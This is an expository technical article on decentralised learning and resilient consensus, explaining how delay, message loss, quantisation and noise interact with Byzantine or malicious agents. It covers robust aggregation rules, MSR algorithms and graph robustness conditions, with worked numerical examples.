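# Decentralised learning with delayed, lost, quantised and noisy messages under adversarial attack

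## How decentralised learning works, what disturbs it and who attacks it

In decentralised learning, many agents train a shared model, or adapt their strategies in a game, without a central server. The agents can be processors in a data centre, phones, cars, hospitals or sensors. Each keeps its own data and exchanges messages only with its neighbours in a network. In the more familiar arrangement, workers send their updates to a central server, which averages them and returns a common model. A server spreads information quickly, but *Stability and Generalization for Decentralized Markov SGD* (2026) lists its weaknesses as limited scalability, communication bottlenecks and a single point of failure.

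Most authors use "decentralised" only for learning without a server. Liu, Bastianello and colleagues (2024), in *A survey on secure decentralized optimization and learning*, also use it for server-based "federated" learning, and call the serverless kind "distributed".

Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2017) proved in *Can Decentralized Algorithms Outperform Centralized Algorithms?* that, after enough rounds, decentralised training needs about as much computation as training with a server, while the busiest machine exchanges messages with a few neighbours instead of with everyone. In their tests on up to 112 graphics processors, the decentralised method ran up to ten times faster than centralised methods on networks with low bandwidth or high latency. These results challenged engineers' long-held view that the serverless design was a compromise for networks that left them no choice.

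### One round of decentralised gradient descent

Suppose each of $n$ agents has a loss function $f_i$, which measures how badly a model fits that agent's data. Together they want the model $x$ that minimises the average loss, $f(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i f_i(x)$. In decentralised stochastic gradient descent, each agent keeps its own copy $x_i$ of the model. In every round it averages this copy with its neighbours' copies and takes a small step downhill on its own loss:

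$$x_i^{t+1}=\sum_{j} W_{ij}\,x_j^{t}-\eta\, g_i(x_i^{t})$$

The gradient $g_i$ points in the direction in which agent $i$'s loss rises fastest, and the agent estimates it from a small random sample of its data. The step size is $\eta$. $W_{ij}$ is the weight that agent $i$ gives to agent $j$'s model (zero if they share no link), and these weights form the mixing matrix. Lian and colleagues average first and then apply the gradient. *Improved Convergence Analysis of Topology Dependence in Decentralized SGD* (Takezawa, Koloskova and Stich, 2026) applies the gradient first and then averages the results. The order matters little, and Lian and colleagues note that their analysis still holds if the steps are swapped.

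Both analyses assume a doubly stochastic mixing matrix, meaning a nonnegative matrix whose rows and columns each sum to one. The row condition makes each agent's result a weighted average of models. The column condition gives every agent's model the same total weight across the network, so averaging brings the models closer together without changing their mean.

A small case makes this concrete. Agents A, B and C sit in a line, with B in the middle. A common way to build the weights, which *Information Entropy-Based Scheduling for Communication-Efficient Decentralized Learning* (2025) describes, is to subtract a multiple of the graph's Laplacian (a matrix with each agent's number of neighbours on the diagonal and −1 for each link) from the identity matrix. With a multiple of one third, this gives

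$$W=\begin{pmatrix}2/3&1/3&0\\1/3&1/3&1/3\\0&1/3&2/3\end{pmatrix}$$

In this example, the model is a single number, and each agent's loss is half the squared distance between that number and the agent's private target. The gradient is then the model minus the target. The targets are 0, 6 and 12, so the best shared model is 6. With a step size of 0.1, one round runs as follows.

| Agent | Model | Target | Gradient | After averaging | After the gradient step |
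|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 | 6 | 5 | 4.4 |
| B | 3 | 6 | −3 | 3 | 3.3 |
| C | 0 | 12 | −12 | 1 | 2.2 |

The network mean rises from 3 to 3.3, towards the optimum, and the distance between A and C shrinks from 6 to 2.2. If the agents keep the same step size, however, they never fully agree. They settle at about 4.62, 6 and 7.38, where each round's gradient step pulls A and C apart by as much as averaging pulls them together. More generally, Liu and colleagues note that with a constant step size the method reaches only a neighbourhood of the optimum, whose radius depends on the step size. With a step size of 0.01, the three agents would settle at about 5.83, 6 and 6.17, much closer together, but they would take longer to get there. The gap remains because the agents have different objectives, known as heterogeneity, so their gradients differ even without noise.

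The eigenvalues of the mixing matrix determine how fast averaging alone removes disagreement. The first eigenvalue is 1 and corresponds to perfect agreement. Each of the others is the factor by which one round of averaging multiplies a particular pattern of disagreement. In the example, one round reduced the agents' deviations from the mean from (3, 0, −3) to (2, 0, −2), so the eigenvalue for that pattern is two thirds. The spectral gap is one minus the second-largest eigenvalue magnitude, which is one third here, and a larger gap means faster agreement. Using one half as the multiple of the Laplacian would raise the gap to one half.

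Sparse networks have small gaps. On a ring of 100 agents, where each agent gives a weight of one third to itself and to each of its two neighbours, the gap is about 0.0013, and the slowest-fading pattern of disagreement takes more than 500 rounds of averaging to halve. Takezawa and colleagues use a related quantity $p$, one minus the square of that eigenvalue, which is between one and two times the gap. It equals 1 when every agent is linked to every other. As the number of agents $n$ grows, $p$ can shrink like $1/n$ on a torus (a grid with joined edges) and like $1/n^2$ on a ring.

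The standard guarantee for the method, from earlier work by Koloskova and colleagues, bounds the average squared gradient over $R$ rounds by an expression of the order

$$\sqrt{\frac{L\sigma^2F_0}{nR}}+\left(\Big(\frac{\sigma^2}{p}+\frac{\zeta^2}{p^2}\Big)\frac{(1-p)L^2F_0^2}{R^2}\right)^{1/3}+\frac{LF_0}{pR}$$

where $L$ limits how sharply the losses curve, $F_0$ is the initial distance from the lowest loss, $\sigma^2$ bounds the variance of the gradient noise and $\zeta^2$ measures heterogeneity. More agents reduce the first term, because their independent noise cancels. The middle term carries the cost of having no server, and a sparse network inflates the heterogeneity in it more than the noise. Even so, the bound is too gloomy about noise. Experimenters had repeatedly found that when agents hold similar data, the shape of the network barely matters. Takezawa and colleagues account for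 much of this by replacing $\sigma^2(1-p)/p$ with an average over all the eigenvalues, $\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\sum_{i\ge2}\lambda_i^2/(1-\lambda_i^2)$. For the three agents in a line, the old factor on $\sigma^2$ is 0.8 and the new one about 0.27.

### Learning in games

Agents can also learn by playing a game, in which case they do not seek a common model. A game consists of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. A player using a mixed strategy chooses among its actions at random with set probabilities. In the repeated games studied in *Corrupted Learning Dynamics in Games* (Tsuchiya, Ito and Luo, 2024), each player picks a mixed strategy in every round, observes what each of its actions would have earned on average against the others' strategies, and adjusts its own strategy. The players send one another no messages, so anything that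 disturbs their learning has to act on the payoffs they observe or the strategies they play.

A player's regret is its cumulative loss minus that of the best fixed action in hindsight. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone, and in an ε-approximate equilibrium no player gains more than ε. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, the two ideas meet. Let $A$ be the matrix of payoffs to the first player, and $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ the players' average strategies over $T$ rounds. The first player's regret is $T\max_x x^\top A\bar{y}$ minus the total payoff it actually received. The second player's regret is that same total minus $T\min_y \bar{x}^\top A y$. Adding the two cancels the total, which leaves

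$$\max_x x^\top A\bar{y}-\min_y \bar{x}^\top A y=\frac{\text{Reg}_1+\text{Reg}_2}{T}$$

The payoff of the average strategies, $\bar{x}^\top A\bar{y}$, lies between the two terms on the left, so neither player can gain more than the right-hand side by deviating. Freund and Schapire proved this in 1999. In matching pennies, for example, the first player wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. Suppose that over 100 rounds the first player mixes evenly and expects to break even, while the second shows heads 60 times. Always playing heads would have earned the first player 20, so its regret is 20. The second player's regret is zero, because every strategy earns the same on average against an even mix. The average strategies form a 0.2-approximate equilibrium, where 0.2 is what the first player could gain per round by switching to heads.

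The cancellation depends on the game being zero-sum. For games with more players or partly shared interests, Tsuchiya and colleagues use a stricter measure called swap regret, which compares a player's results with those it would have had if it had replaced each action with some other action every time it played it. Low swap regret leads to a correlated equilibrium, in which no player gains by deviating from the action a common signal recommends to it.

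Ordinary learning algorithms have regret of order $\sqrt{T}$, so the distance from equilibrium falls like $1/\sqrt{T}$. In self-play, where all players run the same algorithm, the distance can fall like $1/T$, because a player can predict its next payoffs from its last ones when the opponents change their strategies slowly. This faster rate depends on every player following the algorithm, and it is likely to be lost if an opponent stops doing so or if payoffs arrive late.

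### Four frictions

A friction is any non-malicious imperfection in learning: delay, message loss, quantisation or gradient noise. The three agents in a line illustrate the effect of each friction.

Delay arises because agents work at different speeds. An old phone finishes its computation after newer ones have moved on, so its gradient was computed on a model that the others have since replaced. Staleness is the number of updates made between the agent reading the model and its gradient being applied. Averaging with an old model also causes errors. If B still holds A's model from an earlier round, when its value was 9, B's average is 4 instead of 3.

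Message loss occurs when packets are dropped, for example on a crowded wireless channel. Suppose A's message never reaches B, and B adds the missing weight to its own model. After averaging, B's model becomes 2, and the network's mean falls from 3 to about 2.67. One lost packet shifts the mean of the whole network because the columns of the mixing matrix no longer sum to one, although the rows still do.

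Quantisation means rounding messages, usually to send a large model over a connection with limited bandwidth. If the agents round what they send to the nearest multiple of 5, the mean after averaging drifts from 3 to about 3.33. A compressor is any map that shortens a message, whether by rounding it, keeping few of its entries or keeping only signs. Gradient tracking, a refinement that removes the bias caused by a constant step size, is in general not robust to quantisation, and Liu and colleagues attribute this to its reliance on averaging.

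Gradient noise comes from estimating a gradient on a small sample of data instead of all of it, which saves computation. If C's sample yields −9 where the full data would yield −12, C ends the round at 1.9 instead of 2.2. Agents may also add noise deliberately to protect the privacy of their data. Noise resembles heterogeneity in any single round because both make honest agents' gradients differ, but over many rounds the noise averages out while the heterogeneity remains.

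### Attackers

An honest agent follows the prescribed algorithm. A Byzantine agent may send arbitrary messages. The name comes from the Byzantine Generals Problem, in which commanders must agree on a plan although some of them are traitors. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip* (He, Karimireddy and Jaggi, 2022) allows Byzantine agents to collude and to know everyone else's data, algorithm and models. A Byzantine agent can also send different values to different neighbours. Liu and colleagues reserve "malicious" for a weaker attacker that must send the same false value to all its neighbours.

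Plain averaging has no defence against even one such agent. In *Byzantine-resilient Decentralized Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved that a single attacker can shift any agent's model by any amount it chooses, even without a direct link to that agent. The attacker only has to send a false value large enough to offset the averaging along the way. In the three-agent line, A sends B a value 90 too high. B gives it a weight of one third and so shifts by 30, and one round later C shifts by 10. To calculate the false value needed, Guo and colleagues' formula takes the intended shift and, for each agent along the path, multiplies it by that agent's number of neighbours plus one.

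The share of attackers in the whole network is a poor measure of danger, because one attacker with heavy links to everyone can do more harm than many that are poorly connected. He et al. instead measure the weight that each honest agent gives to its Byzantine neighbours, and write $\delta_{\max}$ for the largest such weight. The shape of the network among the honest agents also matters, since they can agree only if enough links join them.

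He and colleagues assume that attackers cannot alter messages between honest agents. An attacker who can do so is called a man in the middle, and the link it controls is a tampered link. If B receives 96 from A, whose true model is 6, B cannot tell from the number alone whether A lied or someone changed the message on the way. The distinction matters because messages can be altered even when every agent is honest.

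In games, an attacker can falsify the payoffs a player observes, so that a bad action looks profitable. A player can also depart from the strategy its algorithm recommends. Tsuchiya and colleagues treat both as corruption. They measure it by adding up the size of the alterations over all rounds, and a limit on that total is called a corruption budget.

Jammers cause messages to be lost, for example by flooding a radio channel, but do not send false ones. To the receiver, the losses look like ordinary bad reception, but they may not be random, because a jammer can choose which messages to block.

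### Aggregation rules that limit outliers

The usual defence replaces the weighted average with robust aggregation, a rule that limits the influence of outliers. Suppose an agent's own value is 10 and its honest neighbours send 8, 11 and 13, so the honest average is 10.5. A Byzantine neighbour then sends a false fifth value, either an extreme one of 100 or a less extreme one of 14.

| Rule | No attacker | Attacker sends 14 | Attacker sends 100 |
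|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10.5 | 11.2 | 28.4 |
| Median | 10.5 | 11 | 11 |
| Trimmed mean | 10.5 | 11.33 | 11.33 |
| Self-centred clipping, radius 3 | 10.5 | 11 | 11 |

The median takes the middle value. The trimmed mean drops the largest and smallest values and averages the rest, here 10, 11 and 13. *BRIDGE* (Yang and Bajwa, 2019), a decentralised method based on the trimmed mean, drops the $b$ largest and $b$ smallest neighbouring values in each coordinate of the model, where $b$ is the number of attackers it is meant to withstand. It always keeps the agent's own value.

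The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the received points. For single numbers it coincides with the median, so it too gives 11. It is robust because the distances are not squared, so every point pulls on it equally hard, however far away it lies. The mean minimises the sum of squared distances, so more distant points pull harder. In several dimensions, the geometric median can differ from the median taken separately in each coordinate. For the points (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0), which lies outside the triangle they form, while the geometric median is the triangle's centre.

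Self-centred clipping starts from the agent's own model and limits how far any neighbour can pull it. He and colleagues, whose ClippedGossip algorithm uses this rule, write it as

$$x_i^{t+1}=\sum_j W_{ij}\big(x_i^t+\text{clip}(x_j^t-x_i^t,\tau_i)\big),\qquad \text{clip}(z,\tau)=\min\!\Big(1,\frac{\tau}{\|z\|}\Big)z$$

With a radius $\tau$ of 3 and equal weights, the differences from 10 are −2, 0, 1, 3 and 90. Clipping reduces the 90 to 3, so the differences sum to 5 and the agent moves up by 1. The attacker can shift the agent by at most 0.6, whether it sends 100 or a million. A radius of zero would remove the attacker's influence, but the agent would also learn nothing from anyone else.

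The attacker gains nothing by exaggerating against any robust rule in the table. In the column for 14, however, every robust rule still ends up above 10.5, and the trimmed mean does slightly worse than the plain mean. Defences of this kind handle false values that stand out from the honest ones. They do little against an attacker who stays within the spread of honest values, for instance by hiding in gradient noise.

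Robust rules can also do harm when there is no attacker. He and colleagues trained a digit classifier, without attackers, on two tightly knit groups of agents joined by a single link. One group held the digits 0 to 4 and the other held 5 to 9. The geometric median and the trimmed mean discarded the other group's models as outliers and reached only about 50 per cent accuracy. Clipping did as well as plain averaging because it limits the influence of an unusual message without discarding it.

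### Does a friction help the attacker?

If an attack on a network with slow links leaves a poor model, the delay may have helped the attacker, or it may have done the same harm by itself. Separating the two takes four runs: one with neither friction nor attack, one with only the friction, one with only the attack, and one with both. Suppose the runs end with these accuracies, in per cent.

| | No attack | Attack | Cost of the attack |
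|---|---|---|---|
| No friction | 90 | 84 | 6 |
| Friction | 88 | 75 | 13 |

The interaction effect is the damage the attack does with the friction minus the damage the same attack does without the friction, here 13 − 6 = 7 points. A positive value means the friction strengthens the attack. The total fall from 90 to 75 splits into 2 points from the friction, 6 from the attack and 7 from their combination.

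A negative interaction effect means that the friction weakened the attack, but the run with both can still have the lowest accuracy of the four. If the friction alone brought accuracy down to 80, and both together to 78, the attack would lower accuracy by only 2 points under the friction, and the interaction effect would be −4. Accuracy also has a floor at random guessing, so if the friction alone is severe enough to reach it, the attack can't lower accuracy any further.

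The comparison is fair only if all four runs use the same aggregation rule, since the rule itself can reduce accuracy. If each accuracy has an independent standard error of 1 point, the interaction effect has a standard error of 2, so a difference of 1 or 2 points between the accuracy lost to the attack with and without the friction means little. The result also depends on whether the attack's effect is measured as a difference or a ratio. For example, error rates might be 10 per cent with neither, 16 with the attack, 20 with the friction and 27 with both. The attack then adds 6 points without the friction and 7 with it, a small positive interaction, but it multiplies the error by 1.6 without the friction and by only 1.35 with it. For games, the same arithmetic works with regret or distance from equilibrium in place of accuracy.

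Theory offers a rougher version of the test. In He and colleagues' bound on the number of rounds ClippedGossip needs, one term multiplies the gradient noise $\sigma^2$ by the attackers' weight $\delta_{\max}$, so increasing either one makes the other add more rounds to the bound. But this is only an upper limit on the damage, so it suggests an interaction without proving that any actual attack achieves it.

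Two other measures complement accuracy. The tolerated fraction is the largest share of Byzantine agents under which a method keeps its guarantee. In the earlier example, if a jammer blocks the honest values 8, 11 and 13, the agent has only its own 10 and the attacker's 100. The median then jumps from 11 to 55 because the attacker supplies one of two values instead of one of five. Detectability is the share of false messages that a test catches at a given rate of false alarms. If a friction widens the range of honest values from 8–13 to 2–20, the test must accept values up to 20, and the attacker can send 20 unnoticed.

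The three yardsticks can disagree because one measures the harm from a particular attack, one the worst case over all attacks, and one how the messages look. If agents send only the sign of a proposed change, +1 or −1, and average the signs, a Byzantine agent can no longer send 100, so a crude attack does less damage. But a false −1 looks the same as an honest one, so no test of a single message can catch it. The tolerated fraction depends on the noise. If all honest agents have the right sign, they outvote any minority of attackers. If noise flips one honest sign in five, each honest agent contributes on average only 0.6 of a vote to the right side, and attackers who make up 37.5 per cent of the network can cancel the honest votes.

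## Reaching agreement when some agents lie

Without the gradient step, decentralised gradient descent reduces to repeated averaging. This is the consensus problem, in which every agent starts with a number and the honest agents must end up with the same number. For this simpler problem, researchers know exactly which networks can withstand a given number of attackers, at least when messages arrive on time. They can then check whether rounding, irregular timing or delay changes which networks can do so.

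*Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks* (LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) sets two requirements, agreement and safety. Agreement means that all honest values converge to a common limit. Safety means that no honest value ever leaves the range of the honest agents' starting values. The limit can be any value in that range, not necessarily the average. Plain averaging is unsafe because a single agent that never changes its value eventually pulls all the others to that value.

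Most of the exact results concern malicious agents, which are weaker attackers that must send the same value to all their neighbours. Liao, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Resilient Coordination for Cyber-Physical Systems Against Malicious Attacks*, consider this model suitable for broadcast networks such as wireless sensors, where every agent in range receives the same message. In peer-to-peer networks, an attacker can send each neighbour a different value.

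### Discarding the extremes

The usual defence is a family of rules known as mean-subsequence-reduced (MSR) algorithms. The agents know an upper limit $f$ on the number of attackers. In LeBlanc and colleagues' version, an honest agent does the following in each round:

1. It collects its neighbours' values and sorts them.
2. Of the values above its own, it discards the $f$ largest, or all of them if there are fewer than $f$. Of the values below its own, it discards the $f$ smallest in the same way.
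3. It moves to a weighted average of its own value and the values that are left.

Suppose $f$ is 1, the agent's own value is 7, and its neighbours send 8, 11, 13 and 100. The agent discards 100, has nothing below 7 to discard, and averages its own value with the remaining three, equally weighted, to get 9.75. The trimmed mean in BRIDGE would also drop 8, the smallest neighbouring value, and give 10.33. An agent at the edge of the range therefore keeps more of the honest values under the MSR rule.

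Every value the agent averages lies between the lowest and highest honest values. If a false value lies above every honest value, only other false values can lie above it. There are at most $f$ false values, so it is among the $f$ largest and the agent discards it. The same argument applies to a false value below every honest value. This safety guarantee holds on any network, but whether the agents reach agreement depends on how they are linked.

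### Why ordinary connectivity is not enough

The connectivity of a network is the smallest number of agents whose removal splits it. If agents know the network's layout and can compare messages that travelled along separate paths, a connectivity of $2f+1$ is enough to reach agreement despite $f$ malicious agents. Under the MSR rule, an agent receives messages only from its neighbours, and high connectivity does not guarantee agreement.

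LeBlanc and colleagues show this with eight agents in two groups of four. Each agent is linked to everyone in its own group and to two agents in the other. The connectivity is 5, which equals $2f+1$ for $f=2$. If one group starts at 0 and the other at 1, each agent receives two values that differ from its own, either both above it or both below it, and discards them. No agent ever changes its value, even though there is no attacker.

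The network lacks an agent with enough neighbours outside its own group. To express this, let $N_i$ be the agents that agent $i$ hears, and for any set $S$ of agents let

$$\mathcal{X}_S^r=\{\,i\in S:\ |N_i\setminus S|\ge r\,\}$$

be the members of $S$ that hear at least $r$ agents outside $S$. A network is $(r,s)$-robust if, for every pair of nonempty sets $S_1$ and $S_2$ with no agent in common, at least one of these conditions holds:

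$$\mathcal{X}_{S_1}^r=S_1,\qquad \mathcal{X}_{S_2}^r=S_2,\qquad |\mathcal{X}_{S_1}^r|+|\mathcal{X}_{S_2}^r|\ge s$$

A network is $(r,s)$-robust if, for any two non-overlapping groups of agents, either every member of one group hears from at least $r$ agents outside that group, or at least $s$ agents across the two groups each hear from at least $r$ agents outside their own group. A network is $r$-robust if it is $(r,1)$-robust, so one such agent is enough. The number $s$ matters because the agents with many outside neighbours could themselves be the attackers.

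LeBlanc and colleagues proved that the MSR rule withstands up to $f$ malicious agents if and only if the network is $(f+1,f+1)$-robust. To see why the condition is sufficient, suppose the honest agents are stuck, some at a top value and others at a bottom value. Let one group contain every agent at or above the top value, and the other every agent at or below the bottom value. Robustness ensures that some honest agent in one of these groups receives values from at least $f+1$ agents outside its group. It discards at most $f$ of these values, so it uses at least one and moves towards the other side. Conversely, if the condition fails for some pair of groups, at most $f$ agents in them receive values from $f+1$ or more agents outside their own group. The attacker takes over those agents and keeps their values fixed, and the honest agents left in each group discard every value from outside it.

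Checking a network for robustness is laborious because the definition covers every pair of groups of agents. Seven agents give 966 such pairs, and a hundred give about $2.6\times10^{47}$. Engineers can avoid this check by designing the network to be robust. *Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness* (2025) is about doing this with few links. *Partial Resilient Leader-Follower Consensus in Time-Varying Graphs* (2025) is about networks whose links change and where some agents follow a leader.

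### Rounding at random

*Resilient Randomized Quantized Consensus* (Dibaji, Ishii and Tempo, 2017) applies the MSR rule to agents that can hold only whole numbers. Each agent has to round its result after averaging, and how it rounds determines whether the agents can agree.

Suppose two honest agents start at 0 and 1, and each gives a weight of 0.3 to the other's value. Averaging moves them to 0.3 and 0.7. If they round to the nearest whole number, they return to 0 and 1 at every step and never agree. Under random rounding, an agent rounds up with a probability equal to the fractional part, so 0.3 becomes 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 with probability 0.7. Both agents then land on 1 with probability $0.3\times0.7=0.21$ and on 0 with the same probability, so they agree with probability 0.42 at each step. The chance that they still disagree after ten steps is about 0.4 per cent.

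Always rounding up would bring this pair to agreement at once, but it fails in other cases. Dibaji and colleagues give the example of agents in a line, starting at 1, 2, 3 and so on, where each hears only the agent before it. Every agent averages its own value with a value one lower, rounds up and gets its own value back, so the agents never agree. Always rounding down fails in the same way if the starting values run in the opposite order.

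In these examples, deterministic rounding prevents agreement even without an attacker. Random rounding removes this obstacle. Dibaji and colleagues proved that with random rounding and simultaneous updates, the honest agents agree with probability 1 if and only if the network is $(f+1,f+1)$-robust. The same condition applies to agents that can hold any real number, so random rounding doesn't reduce the number of attackers the network can withstand.

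Reaching agreement this way may take longer, however. Dibaji and colleagues prove that, from any state, a run of roundings has some chance of bringing all honest agents into agreement, and that they then stay in agreement. Such a run could be rare in a large network, and they leave the speed of agreement as an open problem.

### Update times the attacker can predict

So far all honest agents have updated at the same moment, but in practice each works at its own pace. *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Asynchronous Robust Networks* (LeBlanc and Koutsoukos, 2012) studies such networks against attackers who know everything and collude, but must broadcast the same message to all their neighbours. An attacker can get around that restriction if update times are predictable.

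Dibaji and colleagues illustrate this with six agents, all linked to one another. Agents 1 and 2 are malicious, and the honest agents 3 to 6 start at 3, 4, 5 and 6. Agents 3 and 4 update only at even steps, and agents 5 and 6 only at odd steps. At even steps the attackers broadcast 1 and 2. With $f=2$, agents 3 and 4 discard these as the two lowest values and 5 and 6 as the two highest, so they use only each other's values and their own. At odd steps the attackers broadcast 7 and 8, and agents 5 and 6 likewise use only each other's values and their own. The two pairs settle on different numbers, although the same network would have reached agreement if all the agents had updated at the same time.

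To fix this, each honest agent decides at random, at each step, whether to update. With this change, $(f+1,f+1)$-robustness is again necessary and sufficient. Dibaji and colleagues explain that the attackers can no longer predict who will update, and that sometimes all honest agents update at once. With an update probability of one half, the four honest agents in the example do so once every 16 steps on average. At such a step, a malicious agent must show them all the same value, even if it knows they are about to update. A long enough run of these steps works just like the synchronous case, and such a run will eventually occur.

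### How delay makes an attacker two-faced

Random timing no longer solves the problem when messages can arrive late. Dibaji and colleagues let each message take up to a fixed number of steps to arrive, and each agent uses the latest value it has received from each neighbour. They show this on a network of seven agents that is (2,2)-robust but not 3-robust, with $f=1$. Honest agents 2, 4 and 6 start at 10, and honest agents 3, 5 and 7 start at 1. Agent 1 is malicious and broadcasts 1 at even steps and 10 at odd steps.

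In the runs with delay, messages from agent 1 to agent 2 arrive 7 steps late at even steps and 8 steps late at odd steps. Agent 2 therefore always receives the value sent at an odd step, which is 10. The delays are swapped for agents 3, 5 and 7, so they always receive 1. Agent 1 still broadcasts a single value at any moment, but it appears to agree with each neighbour. Random update times make no difference because the deception holds at every step.

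Dibaji and colleagues also tried a network with five fewer links, which is no longer (2,2)-robust, and one with five more, which is 3-robust.

| Network | Timing | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Five links fewer | Simultaneous updates | No agreement |
| Original, (2,2)-robust | Simultaneous updates | Agreement on 8 after 17 steps |
| Original, (2,2)-robust | Fixed, alternating updates | No honest agent moves |
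| Original, (2,2)-robust | Random updates | Agreement on 7 after 28 steps |
| Original, (2,2)-robust | Delay, fixed updates | Split between 1 and 10 |
| Original, (2,2)-robust | Delay, random updates | Split between 1 and 10 |
| Five links more, 3-robust | Fixed, alternating updates | Agreement on 4 after 20 steps |
| Five links more, 3-robust | Delay, fixed updates | Agreement on 5 after 19 steps |
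| Five links more, 3-robust | Delay, random updates | Agreement on 4 after 32 steps |

Each result comes from a single run of a random process, so small differences in speed mean little. The split under delay is clear, though, and fits the theory. Dibaji and colleagues proved that $(2f+1)$-robustness (3-robustness for $f=1$) is enough for agreement despite delay. An agent discards up to $f$ values from the other camp, so it moves towards that camp only if it receives at least $f+1$. Up to $f$ of its neighbours outside its own camp may be attackers that appear to be inside it, so the agent needs $2f+1$ outside neighbours to be safe. This argument counts only the attackers next to each agent, so it also holds when the network contains many more than $f$ attackers, provided no honest agent has more than $f$ malicious neighbours.

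The seven-agent network shows that (2,2)-robustness isn't always enough under delay, but it doesn't prove that every network needs 3-robustness. The known necessary condition, $(f+1,f+1)$-robustness, is still weaker than the known sufficient one. Rounding doesn't cause this gap. In *Resilient Consensus of Second-Order Agent Networks*, Dibaji and Ishii (2017) studied vehicles with real-valued positions and velocities, and also needed more connectivity with delays than with simultaneous updates.

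In the simulation, only the attacker's messages arrived late, and the attacker chose the delays. An attacker can always hold back its own messages, but this helps it only if the other agents accept old values, which they have to do in a network where honest messages are often late.

### Agreement when everyone is linked

Computer scientists studied the problem much earlier on complete networks, in which every agent hears every other, and usually assumed Byzantine attackers. A single faulty agent can make exact agreement impossible if the honest agents update asynchronously and follow a deterministic rule, as Yuan and Ishii (2022) recall in *Resilient Consensus with Multi-hop Communication*. In 1986, Dolev and colleagues therefore asked only for approximate agreement, where honest values have to end up within a small distance of one another. Their agents discard the $f$ largest and $f$ smallest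 values they receive and average a selection of the rest.

The number of agents needed depends on how much two honest agents' lists of values can differ. If all $n$ messages arrive on time, the lists differ in at most $f$ entries, the ones from Byzantine agents. After discarding, each agent has $n-2f$ entries left. If that is more than $f$, the two agents must have an entry in common, which brings their averages closer together. This requires $n\ge3f+1$.

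Without a limit on delay, an agent can't wait for all $n$ messages, because the attackers may never send theirs. It has to continue after receiving $n-f$. Two agents' lists can now differ in up to $2f$ entries, $f$ because the agents heard from different senders and $f$ because attackers told them different things. Discarding $2f$ entries leaves $n-3f$, which has to exceed $2f$, so $n\ge5f+1$. With one attacker, the minimum rises from four agents to six.

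Abraham, Amit and Dolev brought the asynchronous minimum back to $3f+1$ in 2004. In their protocol, before accepting a value, the agents tell one another what they have heard, so a Byzantine agent can't get two honest agents to accept different values from it. The agents also wait until any two of them are guaranteed to have enough values in common. These steps require many more messages.

| Method on a complete network | Attacker | Timing | Agents needed | Tolerated fraction |
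|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolev and colleagues | Byzantine | Synchronous | $3f+1$ | Below 1/3 |
| Dolev and colleagues | Byzantine | Asynchronous | $5f+1$ | Below 1/5 |
| Abraham, Amit and Dolev | Byzantine | Asynchronous | $3f+1$ | Below 1/3 |
| MSR rule | Malicious | Simultaneous or random updates, no delay | $2f+1$ | Below 1/2 |
| MSR rule | Malicious | Limited delay | $4f+1$ is enough | Below 1/4 |

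The last two rows follow because a complete network of $n$ agents is $r$-robust only for $r$ up to $n/2$, rounded up. Dibaji and colleagues make the stronger claim that, with fixed update times, agreement is impossible with fewer than $4f+1$ agents. But the attack in their six-agent example works only if each honest camp has at most $f$ members, which means at most $3f$ agents in total. The example therefore doesn't settle whether agreement is possible with $3f+1$ to $4f$ agents.

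Delay lowers the fraction of lying agents that each of the two simple trimming rules can tolerate. It doesn't lower that fraction when agents first compare what they have heard, so much of the harm from delay comes from accepting values without checking them against what other agents received.

### Relaying messages over several hops

Relaying can also make up for missing links in sparse networks. Yuan and Ishii let each agent pass on its neighbours' values, together with a record of the path each message took. In a ring of four agents, numbered in order, if agents 1 and 2 form one group and agents 3 and 4 the other, each agent has only one neighbour outside its group. The ring is therefore not (2,2)-robust, and the MSR rule can't protect it against even one malicious agent. If the agents also receive values from two hops away, the ring becomes (2,2)-robust without new links.

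In a simulation, the agents in such a ring started with values 1, 2, 4 and 6, and agent 1, the attacker, moved its value up and down in a wave. The honest agents failed to agree using direct messages alone but agreed with two-hop relaying, even though the attacker also falsified the values it passed on.

Relaying makes the discarding step more complicated, because one attacker can corrupt several messages. In Yuan and Ishii's example, agent 1 has the value 2 and receives 4 from agent 2, 100 from agent 3 and 10 from agent 5. Each of these three also relays the value of agent 4, which is 8, but agent 3 is malicious and reports it as 100. If agent 1 discarded only the single largest value, one of the two 100s would remain and raise its average to 22.

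To prevent this, agent 1 looks for the smallest set of agents that could have produced or altered all the suspicious values. Agent 3 alone could account for both values of 100. Explaining the 10 as well would require a second attacker, but $f = 1$ allows only one. Agent 1 therefore discards both 100s, keeps the 10 and moves to 6.4. The method relies on attackers being unable to disguise which path a message took, and Yuan and Ishii suggest digital signatures to help expose such attempts.

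Their conditions have the same form as before, except that they count separate paths of limited length instead of direct neighbours. With simultaneous updates, $(f+1,f+1)$-robustness over several hops is necessary and sufficient. With delay, $(2f+1)$-robustness is sufficient. Even with relaying, honest agents must outnumber attackers, and each agent needs at least $2f$ direct neighbours.

In simulations with 100 sensors on a grid and up to 11 attackers, Yuan and Ishii ran each combination of attacker count and radio range 50 times. A second hop raised the success rate in almost every case, most of all when attackers were few and the range was short, while a third hop added little. But every hop takes time, and longer delays require more robustness. Still, one six-agent network that isn't 2-robust with direct messages becomes 3-robust with two hops, which is enough to withstand one malicious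 agent despite delay.

### What changes when the agents also learn

LeBlanc and colleagues note that if each agent starts with the model that minimises its own loss, any agreement within the honest range is an estimate of the best shared model with limited error. That limit can be loose. In the earlier example with targets 0, 6 and 12, the best shared model is 6, with an average loss of 12. If an attacker steers everyone to 0, the average loss is 30, but agreement and safety still hold because 0 is within the honest range.

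In the runs with seven agents, the honest starting values averaged 5.5, but the agents settled on values from 4 to 8. Random rounding caused part of this spread. The MSR rule also contributed, because discarding some neighbours' values no longer preserves the network's mean, whereas mixing with a doubly stochastic matrix would.

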